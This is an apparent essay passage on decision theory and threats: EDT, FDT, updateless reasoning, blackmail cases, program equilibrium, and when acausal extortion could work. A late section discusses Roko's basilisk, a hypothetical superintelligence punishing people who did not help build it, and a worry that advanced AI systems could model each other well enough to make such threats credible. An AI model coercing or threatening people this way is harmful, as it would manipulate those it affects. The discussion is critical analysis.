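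John now sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, the light is good evidence that the captors will torture him, and he should be 90% confident that they will. If he is someone who pays, he sees red more often, sometimes only because he has rigged the device, so the light is weaker evidence. In one version of the case, he should then be only about 86.7% confident. If he cares enough about that difference, under EDT he should pay.

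Isaacs and Levinstein point out that John gets nothing for his dollar. The coin has already landed, and the captors torture people who pay exactly as often as people who don't. The argument from average returns, which supported taking one box, counts against EDT here because people who don't pay are just as safe and keep their money.

The calculation depends on how John should reason when he doesn't know which round he is in. On one minority view, paying would make no difference to his confidence. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore add a second coin, which makes one of the two flashes bright and the other dim, so John never has the same experience twice. They argue that all the main views then agree on the figures of 90% and 86.7%.

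It may still be sensible for the headwoman to refuse. The captain's oath depended on what he expected of her, whereas the coin and the termites didn't depend on what anyone would do. But that difference doesn't appear in the EDT formula. If a lower probability of harm given an act is always reason enough to perform it, provided the act has only a small downside, then John should pay his dollar and the homeowner should pay her thousand. An evidentialist has to accept those results or explain what else the headwoman's reason to refuse depends on.

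### How evidentialists reply

Ahmed questions what makes a theory ostrich-like. As Isaacs and Levinstein report his view, a theory is ostrich-like if it recommends manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. EDT doesn't recommend this. Suppose the headwoman could take a drink that would convince her that no captain ever swore an oath. Her present probability that the village will burn is the same whether or not she takes it, so EDT gives her no reason to drink. She values refusing to give in to the threat because, given her present beliefs, it is evidence that the village won't burn, not because she would feel calmer afterwards. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill, but they think John's payment is a similar mistake.

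Anthony DiGiovanni accepts EDT's implication that the homeowner in the termite case should pay. In *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), he argues that once she has a letter from a perfect predictor, it is logically impossible for her to refuse and then find that her house is sound. She may wish she had been the kind of person who never pays. EDT would have let her commit to refusing if she had thought of it earlier, but she didn't, and now she must choose from the options that remain.

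His wider aim is to defend an agent who follows EDT and also updates on evidence about her own situation, such as the fact that she exists or is awake now. Critics object that such an agent will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose. DiGiovanni takes his example from the philosopher Rachael Briggs. Scientists toss a fair coin on Sunday and put a woman called Beauty to sleep. If the coin lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and she can't tell the two days apart. With the margins in the bets set at $1, they offer her these terms:

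| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet offered on Sunday | Wins $17 | Loses $14 |
| Bet offered at each waking | Loses $19 | Wins $6, twice |
| Total if she accepts every bet | Loses $2 | Loses $2 |

The Sunday bet is worth $1.50 to her on average, so she accepts it. When she wakes, she considers tails twice as likely as heads under one common rule for such cases, because she would be woken twice on tails. She also knows that if she accepts on one day she will accept on the other, so she counts the winnings on tails double. She therefore values the second bet at about $1.67 and accepts it too.

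DiGiovanni replies that the objection conflates two situations. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, then under EDT she should take only the first bet, and she avoids the loss. If she can't, she will wake up with a real choice and good reason to think the coin landed tails, and she should act on that belief. The loss was certain when viewed from Sunday, but she is no longer deciding then, and in his view a world in which the coin landed the other way doesn't exist.

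The same reasoning supports complying in the message version. Before the trader lands, the headwoman should bind herself to refuse, if she can. If she hasn't done so by the time she hears of the oath, she knows that her stubbornness did not deter the captain. Refusing then would mean giving up the village for the sake of possibilities she knows to be unreal.

A commenter on the essay found this position odd because any agent able to change itself would choose to stop updating in this way. Most agents would then eventually descend from ones that had made the change, and almost nobody would reason as DiGiovanni recommends. DiGiovanni answered that those agents don't update because a predecessor bound them not to, which isn't true of him. He admits that he can't refute someone who takes it as a basic principle that decisions should be best from an earlier point of view. Under his position, the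 headwoman loses 6.1 units on average instead of 3.5 if she expects news and can't bind herself.

In his later essay, DiGiovanni questions whether a strong feeling that nobody should pay is itself a reason to reject EDT. He shares the intuition behind such cases, that we shouldn't make choices just to get good news. But he also feels strongly that he should cooperate with a copy of himself, which seems to be managing the news too. He thinks a philosopher should find the reasons behind each intuition and judge them on their merits. If nobody can explain why a logical link between two choices matters without appealing to good news, and the other arguments for EDT are strong enough, he may accept news management. This weakens XOR Blackmail and Torture as refutations of EDT, but it gives a causalist no positive reason to adopt EDT.

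### Do people choose acts for what they indicate?

Psychologists have tested whether people reason this way. Their findings bear on what Ahmed calls descriptive decision theory, which predicts how people choose. The results can't settle how people should choose, because the subjects may be mistaken.

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercise. The students believed they were in a study of the medical and psychological aspects of athletics, according to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023). The researchers told them that people have one of two types of heart, and that one type goes with more illness and an earlier death. Half the students heard that people with the healthy type tolerate the cold better after exercise, and the other half heard that they tolerate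 it less well.

Keeping an arm in cold water can't change the type of heart a person has. But in the second test, almost all the students changed their times in the direction that indicated a healthy heart, according to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, an archived set of graduate students' notes on the paper. Those who had heard that tolerance was a good sign kept their arms in the water longer, and the others took them out sooner.

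In the second experiment, participants imagined that they supported Party A in a country with two parties of 4 million supporters each and 4 million independents. One group read that supporters of both parties would turn out at equal rates, so the independents would decide the election. The other group read that the independents were evenly split, so the party that got more of its supporters to the polls would win. In the second group, a participant's decision to vote was a sign that people like him would vote, and that his party would win.

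People in the second group were more willing to vote and more likely to think that their own vote would affect whether other supporters voted. That makes the result harder to read as support for EDT, because someone who believes his vote will bring others to the polls has a causal reason to vote, even though the belief is false. Wikisum adds that answers to an imaginary scenario may not match what people do in real elections.

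Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky came closer to the threat example in *Thinking through Uncertainty* (1992). They had 80 Princeton students play a series of one-off prisoner's dilemmas against different opponents. Sometimes a player learned the opponent's choice before making her own. When players knew their opponent had defected, 3% cooperated, and when they knew their opponent had cooperated, 16% did. When they didn't know, 37% cooperated.

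EDT predicts a pattern of this kind for players who expect others to think as they do. While a player doesn't know her opponent's choice, her own cooperation is evidence that the opponent cooperated too. Once she knows it, her choice gives her no further evidence about it, just as the headwoman's refusal stops being reassuring when the trader lands. Shafir and Tversky suggested another explanation, quasi-magical thinking, in which people may act as if they could influence an outcome without believing that they can. Players who don't know what the other has done may also never think through both cases, and so not notice that they would defect in each.

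Later work looked at when people treat their own acts as evidence. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) distinguished between intervening on something and observing it. They proposed that people can deceive themselves about what their acts indicate only if the situation is vague enough for them to regard an intervention as an observation, and tested this in four experiments with a dot-tracking task. The headwoman's growing resolve is vague enough for this, since she can think of it as a choice she is making or as a fact she is discovering about herself.

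## The functional and updateless view: choose a policy and do not update on the threat

An evidentialist headwoman would leave the beach empty on Monday and start carrying grain down on Tuesday, after the trader brought word of an oath. A headwoman who follows FDT would leave the beach empty on both days. She knows on Tuesday that the captain has sworn the oath and that her refusal can't undo it. But she thinks that whether he swore it depended on how she would respond to hearing about it, and that she should choose her response with that in mind.

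### Choosing an output

Yudkowsky and Soares present CDT, EDT and FDT as three ways of imagining what would happen if one chose differently. Under each theory, an agent imagines what would happen if she took each option, then takes the one with the best outcome. An FDT agent imagines her decision procedure giving a different output for each option, along with a change in any prediction that someone made by working through the same procedure.

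In the no-message version of the numerical example, the target goes through these steps:

1. It supposes that its decision procedure, given what it knows, outputs "refuse".
2. It works out what depends on that output. The target would refuse, and a responsive agent that had modelled its reasoning would probably have foreseen this and not committed. An unconditional agent would have committed anyway.
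3. It calculates the expected loss. The probability of a commitment is 0.035, so the loss is 3.5.
4. It supposes instead that the procedure outputs "comply". The probability of a commitment is now 0.305, and the loss is 20 whether or not anyone has committed.
5. It compares the two losses and refuses.

In symbols, if V is the value of the outcome and x is what the agent has observed, she chooses the act *a* that gives the highest value of:

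E(V | do(FDT(x) = a))

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It means that the agent sets one variable directly, recalculates whatever depends on it, and leaves everything else alone. That variable is the physical act in CDT and the output of the procedure in FDT. To use the formula, an agent needs a map of what depends on her output, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody yet knows how to work out such a map from observation.

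FDT gives the same losses as EDT, 3.5 and 20. The two theories differ when the target's choice is correlated with the distant agent's for some reason other than prediction. Suppose hard winters make captains desperate and islanders timid. The headwoman's resolve would then be a sign of a mild winter, and so of fewer oaths. Under EDT, that is a reason to refuse, unless she already knows what the winter was like. Under FDT it is not, because no captain consulted her reasoning, and a different decision from her would not have changed the weather.

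Unlike CDT, FDT also gives every target in the example the same advice, because its calculation doesn't include the target's forecast of its own behaviour. Under CDT, that forecast affected the decision, and a target that began 30% confident of refusing reasoned its way into complying.

### Why the news should not change the answer

Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory* (UDT) in 2009. As the Longterm Wiki summarizes it, an agent does what she would have bound herself to do before she had observed anything about the world. She still reacts to what she sees, since her policy may be to carry an umbrella when it rains. But she judges the whole policy by her earlier beliefs and doesn't reconsider it when it rains.

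FDT concerns what an agent should treat as depending on her choice, while updatelessness concerns which beliefs she should use to weigh the results, so she can accept one without the other. An updateless evidentialist, for example, compares policies using the conditional probabilities she held before any news arrived. In XOR Blackmail she would keep her money, because before the letter came, her willingness to pay was not evidence about termites. She would still take a hard winter into account if it were more likely given one policy than another.

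Yudkowsky and Soares combine the two ideas. A follower of CDT or EDT adds an observation to her beliefs and then compares her options, while a follower of FDT uses the observation to identify which output she is choosing. The headwoman has heard of an oath, so she asks what her procedure should output when it receives that news. When she imagines a different output, she allows that the news might never have come. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a complete policy, with an act for every possible observation, but they think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

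On this view, the headwoman makes a mistake if she treats the oath as settled when deciding how to respond. The captain chose whether to swear it based on what he thought she would do when she heard of it. If she sets the probability of an oath to 1 on hearing the news, she ignores the one way her answer mattered, which was through its influence on whether he swore. Refusing on Tuesday is part of being the kind of person captains seldom swear oaths against.

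Yudkowsky and Soares support this with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to town only if he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. He values his life at $1,000,000. Once he is in town, both CDT and EDT recommend keeping the money, so he can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave him behind. If she is equally accurate about everyone, a man who would pay loses $10,990 on average and a man who wouldn't loses $990,000. Many people think he should pay, even though he is already safe by then.

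They also argue that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. An evidentialist headwoman who couldn't bind herself would give up as much as 2.6 units to keep the trader away. Under FDT she would give up nothing, since she would refuse whether or not she heard his news.

### Mechanical Blackmail

Mechanical Blackmail, a case devised by Soares and Fallenstein, is the threat in Yudkowsky and Soares that is most like the captain's. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and her victim. She has written a program that sends the victim a letter and publishes the information unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay on receiving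 the letter, and she predicts perfectly.

This is a threat in Schelling's sense, because by then the blackmailer would rather the information stayed secret, and she has bound herself by handing the decision to a machine.

A victim who follows CDT or EDT pays once she has the letter, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this and runs the program. A victim who follows FDT compares two scenarios. If her procedure outputs "pay" when it receives a letter, the blackmailer sends one and she loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", the blackmailer, who predicts perfectly, sends no letter and she loses nothing. She therefore refuses.

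Yudkowsky and Soares then consider a blackmailer who sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose there is a 0.09% chance that the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for a policy of paying, so a follower of FDT refuses. She does so even with the letter in her hand, knowing that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that she is about to lose $1,000,000. If the error rate were above 0.1%, she would pay. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which she would pay, but this doesn't fit its own figures.) So a follower of FDT doesn't refuse every threat. Her choice depends on how well the threatener predicts and whether the threatener acts on the prediction.

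Under both FDT and CDT, the homeowner in XOR Blackmail should keep her money, but they differ over what she should imagine when she considers paying. Under FDT, she imagines the same termites but no letter. Under CDT, she imagines the same termites and the same letter, which means imagining that an infallible predictor has made a mistake.

### The message version, policy by policy

The same method works for the message version of the numerical example, in which the target hears of any commitment that exists. If it hears nothing, no harm is coming and it keeps the 20, so it only has to choose what to do if it hears of a commitment.

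| | Refuse on hearing of a commitment | Comply on hearing of a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a responsive agent exists and commits | 0.015 | 0.285 |
| Chance that an unconditional agent exists and commits | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Total chance of a commitment | 0.035 | 0.305 |
| Loss when there is one | 100 | 20 |
| Average loss | 3.5 | 6.1 |

An FDT target therefore refuses, and loses 2.6 less on average than a target that complies when threatened. The gain comes entirely from responsive agents, against whom a refuser loses 1.5 on average and a complier loses 5.7. The refuser does worse against unconditional agents, losing 2 on average where a complier loses 0.4, because its policy does nothing to deter them. In this example, the refuser's advantage of 4.2 against responsive agents outweighs its disadvantage of 1.6 against unconditional ones, but it might not if there were more unconditional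 agents or if the responsive ones were less accurate.

Refusing hurts the few refusers who are threatened anyway. Out of 1,000 refusers, 35 will learn that a distant agent has committed to a threat. Each could give in and lose 20 units, but refuses and faces a certain loss of 100. In 15 of these cases, a responsive agent misread the target. In the other 20, the agent was unconditional, so no policy could have prevented the threat. A refuser who learns of the commitment therefore knows that it is about to lose 80 units more than it needs to, and that it is probably facing an unconditional agent.

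A defender of FDT accepts this as the drawback of a policy that keeps most refusers from being threatened at all. The main dispute is whether that gives the unlucky 35 a reason to refuse.

### Should a good disposition decide the act?

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz finds it insane to accept ruin rather than pay a blackmailer $1. He makes his case as hard for FDT as he can. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so someone who would refuse may still be blackmailed. The victim is also certain never to face anything similar again, so refusing can't build a reputation. Schwarz admits that his judgement is not much of an objection by itself, because neither side can prove its view from premises the other accepts.

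Schwarz's argument depends on how one measures doing well. Among people who have already received a blackmail demand, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Refusers do better only if one also counts the demands they never receive. Schwarz thinks this second comparison makes sense for an engineer who wants to choose a disposition that will serve an agent well over its whole life, but the victim is only choosing whether to hand over a dollar.

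The blogger Bentham's Bulldog draws the same distinction in a 2026 critique, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. Critics of FDT can agree that it is better to be someone who never gives in to blackmail, but they deny that this makes giving in irrational once the blackmail has come.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a correct theory of rational choice should endorse its own use. CDT fails this test because, by its own standard, a causalist who expects to face predictors should make herself stop following it. Some causalists, including Joyce, accept this result. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve the word "rational" for procedures that an agent would keep after thinking about them, which is partly a decision about how to use the word. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who attributes much of academics'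 lack of interest in such theories to a disagreement over what decision theory is for.

The word matters less to a headwoman who has just heard about the oath. She wants to know whether to carry the grain down, and she will be persuaded by an argument about which headwomen do best on average only if she already thinks she should act as the best kind of headwoman would.

Schwarz also notes that an agent can resist threats without giving up CDT, if it cares about the right things. A victim with a strong sense of pride might rather be ruined along with his blackmailer than submit. In the message version, suppose that giving in hurts the target's pride as much as losing a further s units. The target then loses the equivalent of 20 + s units by complying and 100 by refusing, so a causalist target refuses whenever s is more than 80. A responsive agent that can foresee refusals will foresee this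 one too, and leaves the proud target alone just as often. Schwarz would rather build agents like this, and he suggests that evolution may have done something similar with people. But a target without this pride can't acquire it by deciding that it would be useful, so it still has to decide what to do.

His case against the rival design also includes an example without threats. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children, and its followers lead worse lives than causalists in the same position. A defender can say that the man gets his existence from the policy, as the hitchhiker gets his survival. But the man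 exists because of his father's disposition, not his own, so even the engineer's argument for choosing one's own dispositions well doesn't apply.

Critics add that anyone can invent a world in which followers of FDT do badly, such as one where a rich eccentric pays people to follow CDT. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, answers that for every such world there is an opposite one in which the eccentric pays people to follow FDT. If the two are equally likely, they cancel out, and the theories can be compared only on problems where outcomes depend on what agents do. At least one commenter doubted that Newcomb's problem qualifies, arguing that its predictor punishes whoever takes the more useful option and that "useful" is itself a causal notion.

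### Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill turns the complaint about dispositions into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who knows exactly what situation she is in and what each act would bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. He argues that any plausible decision theory ought to agree, because the choice doesn't depend on probabilities.

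FDT breaks this principle in a case called Bomb. You must take one of two boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100 and is safe. A predictor put a bomb in Left if he expected you to take Right, and put nothing there if he expected you to take Left. He errs once in a trillion trillion times. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* sets out a version in which the boxes are transparent, so you can see the bomb in Left, and his prediction was about what you would do on seeing it. You are also the last person in the universe, and nobody will predict you again.

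FDT recommends Left, even though Left will kill an agent who sees the bomb. An agent who would take Left on seeing a bomb almost never sees one. Even if she values her life at a trillion dollars, that policy costs her far less than a cent on average, while a policy of taking Right costs her almost exactly $100.

The message version has the same structure with less extreme numbers. After the trader lands, the headwoman knows that she will lose 100 if she refuses and 20 if she complies, whichever kind of captain swore the oath. By Guaranteed Payoffs, she should put out the grain.

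One reply is that Guaranteed Payoffs also applies to the hitchhiker. Once he reaches town, he knows what each choice would bring, so the principle implies that he should keep his $1,000. Anyone who thinks he should pay must therefore reject the principle. But the intuition that he should pay may come partly from the feeling that he owes something to the woman who saved his life, whereas the headwoman owes the captain nothing.

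*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that critics overlook the stipulated link between the agent's choice and the prediction in these cases. A critic can accept the link and still object. MacAskill's agent knows that the predictor is almost always right, but she can also see that if she takes Left, he was wrong about her this time.

Other defenders suggest that an agent who sees the bomb can't be sure that she is real. The predictor may have simulated her, in which case she is probably the simulation, and she loses nothing by taking Left and saves the real agent $100. Bentham's Bulldog objects that the simulation might not be conscious, in which case a conscious agent would know she wasn't the simulation. A reader answered that if consciousness distinguishes the two, the simulation isn't a good guide to what the real agent will do. Even if the suggestion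 works in Bomb, it does little to help the headwoman, because the captain has only a rough idea of how islanders think and she has no reason to suspect that she is a simulation.

### Ransomware and the losing branch

A more recent reading, from the same 2026 discussion as Bentham's Bulldog's critique, treats the predictor in Bomb as a player in a game, which makes the case look less strange. Suppose an extortionist can break into a company's computers and encrypt its data. The company can then pay $100 to get the data back, or refuse and take a large loss. Attacking a company that refuses wastes effort and may bring in the police, so the extortionist first predicts what the company would do and attacks only if he expects it to pay.

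Paying corresponds to taking Right, refusing corresponds to taking Left, and the encrypted data corresponds to the bomb. This case adds only that the extortionist loses something if the company refuses, so he has a reason to spare companies that would refuse. Once in a trillion trillion attempts, he misjudges such a company and attacks it. The company then loses its data because of its policy of refusing, which protects it in every other case. In games, a strategy that loses in one branch and gains in the others often does well overall.

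On this reading, the problem becomes a game because the extortionist has to predict how the company would respond to an attack that may never happen, whereas the predictor in the ordinary Newcomb's problem only needs to know what the agent will do. The captain in the message version is like the extortionist, since he asks how the headwoman would answer news that she will hear only if he swears. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) quotes a letter to MIRI whose writer had already suggested that FDT might be a way of describing such games properly, after which ordinary game theory would give the right answer.

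The comparison shows that refusing can be a sensible policy, which most critics accept, but not that a company should still refuse after the attack. Real companies that refuse to pay often want to discourage the next attacker, and both MacAskill and Schwarz remove that motive from their cases. Without it, critics who evaluate the choice given the attack and defenders who evaluate the whole policy are left with the old dispute over whether to keep a commitment that no longer benefits whoever made it.

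### When do two processes match?

A critic who accepts judging policies may still doubt that FDT identifies the right ones. FDT must distinguish logical dependence from mere correlation. Soares and Levinstein do this by asking whether two systems compute the same mathematical function, so anyone applying FDT has to know when they do.

MacAskill illustrates the difficulty with two calculators, an ordinary one and one from a foreign country that puts a minus sign in front of a result exactly when the ordinary one would leave it out. The two are doing the same arithmetic if the minus sign means there what a blank means here, but the foreign calculator gets everything wrong if the sign has its usual meaning. MacAskill thinks nothing about the machines themselves determines which description is right. Bentham's Bulldog takes up the argument.

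Bentham's Bulldog argues that FDT then gives no advice even in Newcomb's problem. A predictor who isn't running an exact copy of the agent's procedure is running a different one, and there seems to be no fact about what the predictor's procedure would output if the agent's gave an output that it can't give. Using probabilities instead, and asking what one would expect the predictor's procedure to do on learning that the agent's had output "refuse", turns FDT into updateless EDT, which again counts the hard winters and other coincidences that FDT was meant to exclude.

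FDT recommends taking both boxes if a crude predictor only picks up some outward sign of what the agent will do, but taking one if a sophisticated predictor reproduces the agent's reasoning. MacAskill also worries that, somewhere in between, a tiny increase in the predictor's sophistication must reverse the advice, even if the predictor's accuracy stays the same.

Under FDT, whether refusing makes a commitment less likely can depend on how responsive agents predict their targets. Suppose they are right 95% of the time because they reconstruct how their targets think. Then refusing lowers the chance of a commitment to 0.035. If they are right just as often because timid people tend to look timid, FDT treats the chance of a commitment as fixed whatever the target chooses, as CDT does. The target may be unable to tell which explanation is true.

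### Supposing what cannot be true

The other technical objection is that it makes no sense, as it stands, to suppose that a fixed procedure gives an output it can't give. Schwarz gives three reasons for this objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

Mathematicians sometimes suppose a falsehood, such as that there is a largest prime, to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. If we applied the same reasoning here, we would have to conclude that if FDT had recommended complying, the captain would have sworn an oath and also would not have sworn one. The target's probabilities would also be inconsistent, because it would still be certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that basic arithmetic rules out. Finally, the supposition covers everyone who ever runs the procedure on that input, and it is unclear whether the procedure's answers to other problems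 would stay the same.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the gap as technical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is impossible. They also argue that an agent doesn't need a complete theory of impossible suppositions. She only needs to know how a particular predictor would have responded to a different output, which people are fairly good at judging. The comparison with mathematicians helps less than it seems to, because a mathematician doesn't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an agent who has finished deliberating knows what she chose.

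They also argue that the objection applies to CDT. If physics settles what an agent will do, then a causalist who compares two acts is imagining at least one that can't happen. Bentham's Bulldog answers that a causalist needs to imagine only the act and its effects, not that the initial state of the universe led to something it couldn't lead to. That departs less from the truth than imagining different mathematics does, though the causalist also has to explain which imaginary world is the relevant one.

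Schwarz's alternative is to suppose that one is the kind of agent who refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar approach, in which an agent asks what would happen if she used a different procedure. They concluded that this doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the predictor studied the procedure she really uses, and she would still have to imagine his prediction changing to match. This seems less of a problem for a captain who judges character, since he would have judged a different character differently. Vivek Hebbar's *Operationalizing FDT* (2026) instead tries to define the impossible supposition precisely, taking a map of logical dependence as given.

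### Pragmatic FDT

Under Pragmatic FDT, a 2026 variant that responds to MacAskill, Schwarz and Bentham's Bulldog, an agent counts a process elsewhere as linked to her own only if she can construct a match between them, test it, and gain by using it. The theory no longer tries to say in general when two procedures are the same. The agent first works out what CDT recommends, then looks for likely matches between her decision process and something in the world. For each match, she finds her best policy on the assumption that the other process will do the same, and weights the result by her probability that the match is real. If no match improves on CDT's recommendation, she follows CDT.

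The two calculators cause no trouble on this approach. A simple rule translates one machine's results into the other's, and an agent would need nothing more to use one to predict the other. The match may also be partial. Two negotiators from the same culture might respond alike to a low offer but differently to everything else. To check a match, an agent can compare the two processes on many inputs, looking especially for cases where their results differ, or examine a predictor's record in randomized trials. The sudden reversal that worried MacAskill remains in pragmatic FDT, and it occurs where a usable match first appears.

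In the running example, let w be the target's probability that it has a real match with responsive agents. If it doesn't, suppose they commit as often as they would against a target that complies, whatever this target does. Refusing then costs 3.5 on average if the match is real and 30.5 if it isn't:

expected loss from refusing = 3.5w + 30.5(1 − w) = 30.5 − 27w

In the no-message version, the target loses 20 by complying, so it should refuse if w is above about 0.39. In the message version, it loses only 6.1 on average by complying when threatened, so it should refuse only if w is above about 0.90. A target that is fairly sure but not certain that distant agents can model its reasoning should therefore refuse in the no-message version, but adopt a policy of complying when threatened in the message version.

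This makes FDT usable by someone who can't settle what an algorithm is, but objections remain. Tests on many inputs show that two processes agree, and Bentham's Bulldog complained that agreement is only a correlation. Defenders answer that a real match must survive attempts to break it, so that the predictions change when the decisions do. That is easier to check with a program one can run repeatedly than with a captain who is weeks away. A target may also find a good match, adopt a policy of refusal and then hear that the distant agent committed anyway. It still has to decide whether to lose 100 for a policy that has already failed to protect it.

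## The sceptical view: the dependence seldom holds for people

Both the evidential and functional arguments for refusing need some connection between the headwoman's choice and the captain's oath. Sceptics accept that two people's choices can depend on each other even when no signal passes between them, but they doubt that someone thinking about a distant threatener has that kind of connection to it. If she doesn't, her growing resolve is no evidence about what the threatener has done.

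### Programs that read each other's code

Researchers can prove the connection exists when the agents are computer programs. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered two players who each write a program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them. Each program reads the other's source code before choosing. A player can submit a program that cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate. Neither player could do better by submitting a different one, because the other program would then defect.

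A stray space in one copy would ruin this arrangement. Barasz and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found a sturdier one, in which a program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such programs both find the proof despite the apparent circularity, even if different people wrote them in different ways.

The logic is shortest in a variant that uses a result called Payor's lemma. Let x stand for "both programs cooperate" and □x for "there is a proof of x". Each program cooperates if it can prove □x → x, meaning that if there is a proof of x, then x is true. Because each can read the other's code, both can also prove that they both follow this rule. The argument then runs as follows:

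1. If x is true, then □x → x is true as well, because an "if" statement with a true conclusion is true.
2. So anyone with a proof of x could extend it into a proof of □x → x.
3. By the programs' rule, a proof of □x → x would lead both to cooperate, which would make x true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together show that if there is a proof of x, then x is true. This is the statement □x → x.
5. The programs have now proved □x → x, so by their rule they both cooperate.

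With the proof method, neither program has to run the other, which avoids an endless chain in which each simulates the other simulating it. In 2019 Andrew Critch extended the method to programs that can search only through proofs of limited length. Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium*, also from 2019, describes a program that usually simulates the other program and copies what it does, but occasionally cooperates without simulating it. If it does this 5% of the time, the chain of simulations between two such programs ends after 20 steps on average.

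Each of these programs has the other's full code, and that code determines what the other does. Anyone who doubts the link between them can change one program and run both again, which is the kind of test that pragmatic FDT requires.

With a threat, the two sides need to know different things. A responsive distant agent has to predict whether the target will comply. This may be easy if it can read the target's code, since a program that always refuses can be one line long. The target has to know that the distant agent reads the code and won't commit to the threat if it finds a refusal there. Otherwise the target can't tell whether refusing makes a commitment any less likely. People have no source code to publish, and they can't read anyone else's.

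### What a person would have to know

The best-known argument that people fall short of this standard concerns a threat from a future AI. In 2010 Roko, a user of the forum LessWrong, suggested that a superintelligence might one day punish people who had foreseen it but hadn't helped to create it, because the prospect of punishment would give them a reason to help. This became known as Roko's basilisk. In 2014 Yudkowsky, whose decision theory had figured in the discussion, explained why he thought the idea failed. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a 2023 post by the LessWrong moderator Raemon, quotes his statement at length.

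Yudkowsky first objects that punishing people uses resources and can't change what they did, though he grants that several decision theories, including his own, challenge that reasoning. His main objection is that a threatener has a reason to bind itself only if the victim could tell a real commitment from a pretended one. The threatener would most like its victim to believe the threat, and then not to carry it out. Similarly, a selfish player in a prisoner's dilemma would most like her opponent to believe that she will cooperate if and only if he does, and then to defect once he has cooperated.

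Yudkowsky thinks that two AI systems might manage this if they knew each other very well and both badly wanted to cooperate. But he thinks nobody on Earth, himself included, knows enough to become a victim of such a threat, even if they tried.

The objection applies to the headwoman on the night before any trader arrives. If fear of oaths in general would make her put out grain, the captain can skip the oath and still find the grain. Swearing helps him only if she can somehow work out, from across the sea, that he is a captain who really swears. If a trader will bring her news of any oath, however, she can tell whether he has sworn, and this gives the captain a reason to swear that Yudkowsky's objection doesn't address.

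In the no-message version of the numerical example, suppose that Yudkowsky is right and responsive agents never commit. Only unconditional agents then commit, so the probability of a commitment is 0.02 whatever the target does. The target loses 2 on average by refusing and 20 by complying. Even a target that follows CDT and fully expects to comply should therefore refuse. A sceptic can recommend refusing without treating the target's resolve as evidence of anything.

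But refusing isn't always better without this dependence. Suppose instead that the agents the target thought were responsive can't predict it and are only guessing. Refusing is still better if half of them commit, as in the earlier case of guessers. If more than 60% commit, complying is better, and the target can't improve its position by becoming more resolute. So it matters whether distant agents have no reason to commit, as Yudkowsky argues, or commit without knowing how the target will respond.

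Raemon adds that imagining a mind isn't the same as modelling it. He thinks that to make a specific, conditional deal with an AI, a person would have to simulate it in great detail, which would take at least a planet-sized brain. Someone who imagines a cruel superintelligence would imagine the same thing whether or not any real one had committed to harming her, so her imagining it gives a real one no reason to commit.

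One worried forum user replied that a detailed model may not be necessary. By this user's account, Yudkowsky had said it could be rational to cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma with an AI from another universe that cared only about making paperclips. The user asked why a rough understanding would be enough for cooperation but not for a threat. A possible answer, based on Yudkowsky's statement, is that both sides of a prisoner's dilemma gain if the connection holds, so both will work to establish it, whereas a victim has no reason to help a threatener make its threats believable.

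The argument also depends on how well the two sides can predict each other. Captains and islanders have dealt with each other for generations, and the headwoman may know from earlier seasons which captains swear and which only boast. She comes much closer to Yudkowsky's standard than someone who imagines a machine that doesn't exist yet. A commenter on Raemon's post worried that advanced AI systems might be able to model each other well enough to make such threats work, in which case the argument reassures only humans.

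### When the demand is unknown

So far the target has known what the distant agent wants. In a forum discussion about threats from future AIs, several people argued that real targets wouldn't know even that. For example, two possible AIs might hate each other and each want to exist. Someone who helped to create one would then please that one but be punished by the other. The headwoman would have the same problem if a second captain burned villages that fed the first.

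Suppose the target thinks there is a probability *a* that some distant agent has committed to punishing it for keeping the 20 units, and a probability *b* that one has committed to punishing it for giving them up. Suppose too that its choice doesn't affect either probability. The expected losses are:

- refuse: 100*a*
- comply: 20 + 100*b*

Complying is better only if *a* exceeds *b* by more than 0.20. If the two are equal, the target gives up 20 units without reducing the danger.

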